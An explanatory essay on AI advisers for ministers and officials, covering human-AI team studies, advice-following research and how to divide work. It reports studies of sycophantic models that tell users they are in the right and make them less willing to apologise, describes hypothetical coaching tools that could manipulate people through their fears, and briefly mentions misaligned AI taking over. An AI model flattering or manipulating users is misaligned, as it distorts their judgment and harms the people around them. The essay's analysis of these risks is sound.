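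A person checking an AI adviser's work is rarely worse than the AI at everything. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. An official who can't follow an adviser's model of how a virus spreads may still notice that its evacuation plan uses a bridge that closed last year. A ministry should therefore decide separately who can check each part of the advice. Delaney suggests that narrow AI systems could do some of the checking, which would save time, though they might miss the same errors as the adviser.

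### From briefings to warnings

Forethought has sketched several tools for individuals that fall at different points between informing people and deciding for them. A "deep briefing" is closest to informing. The minister describes her decision, and the system asks what matters to her, reads her email and files, and looks up how similar decisions turned out. It works out who has a stake and how much power they have, then generates options and looks for weak points in each. She gets a short summary that marks the system's confidence in each claim. She can expand any part, or change an assumption and rerun the analysis. Forethought expects current models to do this well in standard situations and worse when the answer depends heavily on details.

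"Reflection scaffolding" is a coach, similar to the Socratic assistants that some philosophers have proposed. The user does most of the talking, and the coach asks questions or objects when that seems likely to help. It might notice from the minister's tone that she is more worried about newspaper headlines than about the virus. It would try to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want, and refer her to expert help if she seemed to be in a mental health crisis.

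A "guardian angel" goes further by interrupting people who haven't asked for help. It runs in the background of the minister's email, documents and phone, looking for signs that she is about to do something she would regret or is too tired to decide well. Depending on the danger, it might show a faint visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. With her permission, it could also alert somebody she trusts. Forethought suggests starting with a tool that catches angry emails and offers to delay or rewrite them. Even this would have to be very reliable. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the 300 emails she sends in a week, it would interrupt her six times needlessly, and she would probably turn it off.

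None of these tools formally takes a decision away from the minister. But if she has five minutes to read each briefing and always picks the option at the top, the system is in effect deciding for her.

Forethought also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people. The coach that notices the minister's fear of bad headlines could use that fear to push her towards a particular choice. Forethought wants developers to judge these tools by whether users still approve of their decisions later, which is a better target than how pleased they are at the time. Asking users later wouldn't catch every problem, though, because a tool might have changed their standards. Forethought also accepts that people can endorse their own decisions even when those decisions are bad for the world.

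### People and AI working together

Even if people keep the final decision, they may not add much to the AI's judgment. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

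Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. It covers 420 papers, and AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but the results closely match the earlier findings, which is reassuring.

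A person can make an AI's decisions worse. Suppose the AI is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and an official about 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Out of every 100 questions, they will on average both be right on 63 and disagree on 34. The AI will be right on 27 of those 34, and the official on 7.

| How the official handles disagreements | Share of correct decisions |
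|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70% |
| Follows the AI half the time, at random | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 90% |
| Always knows who is right | 97% |

In the second row, the official does better than she would alone but worse than the AI, which is the same pattern as in the meta-analyses. To improve on the AI, she has to be nearly four times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right (27/7 = 3.9). Asking her to "use her judgment" gives her no way of doing this, because she would need to know something about when the AI fails.

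These experiments measured performance on tasks researchers could score, so they are good evidence about the minister's estimate of an accident rate but poor evidence about how much weight she should give to consent. Results also varied widely between experiments, so an average is a weak guide to any particular ministry.

### What people do with personal advice

People already ask chatbots about serious matters. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of requests for personal guidance, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and money 11 per cent, according to Anthropic figures reported in the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Some users asked about medicine doses or infant care. Some told Claude that they couldn't afford professional help, so without AI they may get no advice.

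*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, whose advice was about hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

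The researchers found no difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice. Even when the advice had serious or irreversible consequences, or took a lot of time to follow, more than 60 per cent said they had followed it. The researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution. A filter also blocked potentially harmful messages, which made up 0.09 per cent of the model's output, so following the advice was fairly safe in this trial.

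However, people who received personal advice were temporarily worse off, and by the follow-up their well-being didn't differ from that of people who had talked about hobbies. Advice can be right without making anyone happier within three weeks, so this result doesn't show that the advice was bad. The trial also had no group that went without a conversation. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt happier right after a short conversation with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal. Any benefit may therefore come mostly from the conversation rather than the advice.

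Regular use may also change whom people ask. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. For some people, the model had access to earlier conversations or information from a survey, while for others it had no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed came mostly from repeated use and less from personalisation. The study also found that asking AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people. However, everyone in the study used an AI, so some of the changes over time might have come from thinking about relationships for a week.

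### Flattering advice

Advice that only tells people what they want to hear does more damage when they follow it readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

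The researchers also ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a franker model. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who got flattery rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points in the imagined dispute and one point in the real one. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason for these effects.

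Both experiments compared one AI with another, so the franker model may have caused some of the difference by making people more self-critical than they would otherwise have been. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. Users also rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to return to it. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more flattering. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes public tests that rank AI systems on how well they avoid flattery, bias and manipulation. Such tests could help a ministry choose an AI adviser, but they would be less useful to people who prefer flattery.

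*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for serious harm to users' judgment in real conversations. It found signs that a user had come to accept a distorted view of reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in a distorted way in 0.018 per cent. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of the first kind and 18,000 of the second. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of use and carried very little of this risk. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These figures could be too low, because conversations rarely reveal what people do afterwards, or too high, because even a tiny rate of false alarms can inflate the count when real cases are so rare.

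### Lost skills and shared mistakes

An adviser could also weaken the judgment people need to check it. Suppose it is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and officials catch 60 per cent of its mistakes, so 2 per cent of decisions go wrong. If officials stop working through cases themselves, they might catch only 20 per cent of its mistakes after some years. Then 4 per cent of decisions would go wrong, even though the adviser hadn't changed.

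There is little direct evidence on how fast people lose skills when they rely on AI advice. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Abraham and Cuckov (2026) cite research finding that getting a finished synthesis from a language model inhibits people from making sense of a subject for themselves. Aviation had a similar problem. In 2013 the American regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode their skills. A ministry could similarly have officials decide some cases without AI and track how well they do. Some skills may not be worth maintaining, such as arithmetic that officials once did by hand and a system now does reliably.

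People who rely on the same adviser share its mistakes, like the five countries that all chose the same type of vaccine. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority vote and each member is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all nine instead follow an adviser that is right 85 per cent of the time, each member will be right more often, but the committee's accuracy will fall to 85 per cent.

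Real committee members also share some of their biases, so the loss may be smaller than this. For example, people and chatbots are both far more likely to advise someone to do more, such as take up yoga, than to stop doing something harmful, according to the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025). The developer of a shared adviser could correct this bias for every user at once, but nobody could do that for millions of friends and relatives.

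Responsibility is harder to share. Parliament can question or dismiss a minister, but not a language model. If the law makes the minister responsible for every decision and she lacks the time or knowledge to check the advice, her signature adds no protection and she takes the blame for somebody else's error. Incentives could make this worse. An official who wrongly follows the adviser can point out that everyone uses it, while one who wrongly overrules it may lose her job. Officials may therefore follow advice that they think is probably mistaken. A ministry that wants people to exercise judgment would have to protect officials who overrule the adviser for good reasons, and occasionally question those who never do.

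### Good advice that nobody follows

Some hopes for AI advisers depend on people listening to them much more. *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests making AI systems good enough at strategy to recognise when it is too dangerous for AI to keep building better versions of itself. They might then persuade or help people to arrange a worldwide pause. According to the post, strategy is easier to teach than philosophy because the goal is clearer and a system can practise on smaller strategic problems. The post also warns that the plan could backfire, because better strategy would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over.

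One reader objected that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the ability to coordinate the world. If so, a machine that gives the same advice adds little unless it has more influence than they do. Another reader thought AI advisers could help if people had good reason to trust them and rivals could trust each other's advisers. Two countries might find it easier to stop racing if a trusted adviser told each of them that the race would ruin both. But this reader expected that kind of trust to require audits and new institutions, whereas strategic skill would probably improve along with the models anyway.

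Ordinary decisions raise similar doubts. Many bad decisions come from stubbornness or a conflict of interest, and often someone in the organisation has already recommended the right course. If the minister wants the laboratory in her own constituency, more advice against it may make no difference. Forethought adds that the people who would gain most from a reflective coach may be the least open to using one, and that this could be a serious problem with leaders in governments and AI companies.

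These doubts are compatible with the British trial, in which three quarters of people followed a chatbot's advice. They had agreed to discuss a problem of their own, and most could act on the advice without anyone's permission. To follow advice, a minister may have to persuade her colleagues and go back on a public promise. Good reasons can help her, because she can repeat them to others. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. But a good justification won't persuade someone who stands to lose from the decision.

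### Dividing the work

The meta-analyses give some support for letting an AI decide alone when it has proved better than people at a task with measurable results and its mistakes can be reversed. For example, a ministry could have such an AI sort routine applications while officials review a random sample. The case for letting an AI decide alone is weak when nobody has tested it on its own, or when one mistake could be catastrophic.

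Giving people and AI different parts of a task is more promising for larger decisions. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results than those with other arrangements, whether researchers compared the combination with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. The combination also improved more on people working alone when the AI explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

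The case for having an official judge before consulting the AI rests more on argument than on direct evidence. In the earlier example, when the official and the AI reach the same answer independently, they are right 95 per cent of the time. Agreement is much weaker evidence if she has read the AI's answer first and simply accepted it. Judging separately would let a ministry concentrate on the one-third of cases where the two disagree, and it would keep officials in practice. It would also make it harder for the AI to flatter the official, provided nobody told it what she thought. But it takes longer, and people may cling to their first answer. A ministry could test the method cheaply by showing the same advice to a random half of its officials before they judge a case and to the other half afterwards.

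For the virus research, the minister could have the adviser search accident records and look for missing options, while her officials ask neighbouring governments what they think of the risk. Before reading any recommendation, she would write down a provisional decision and her reasons. If the adviser then disagreed, she could see which of her reasons it disputed and ask someone who knows the subject.
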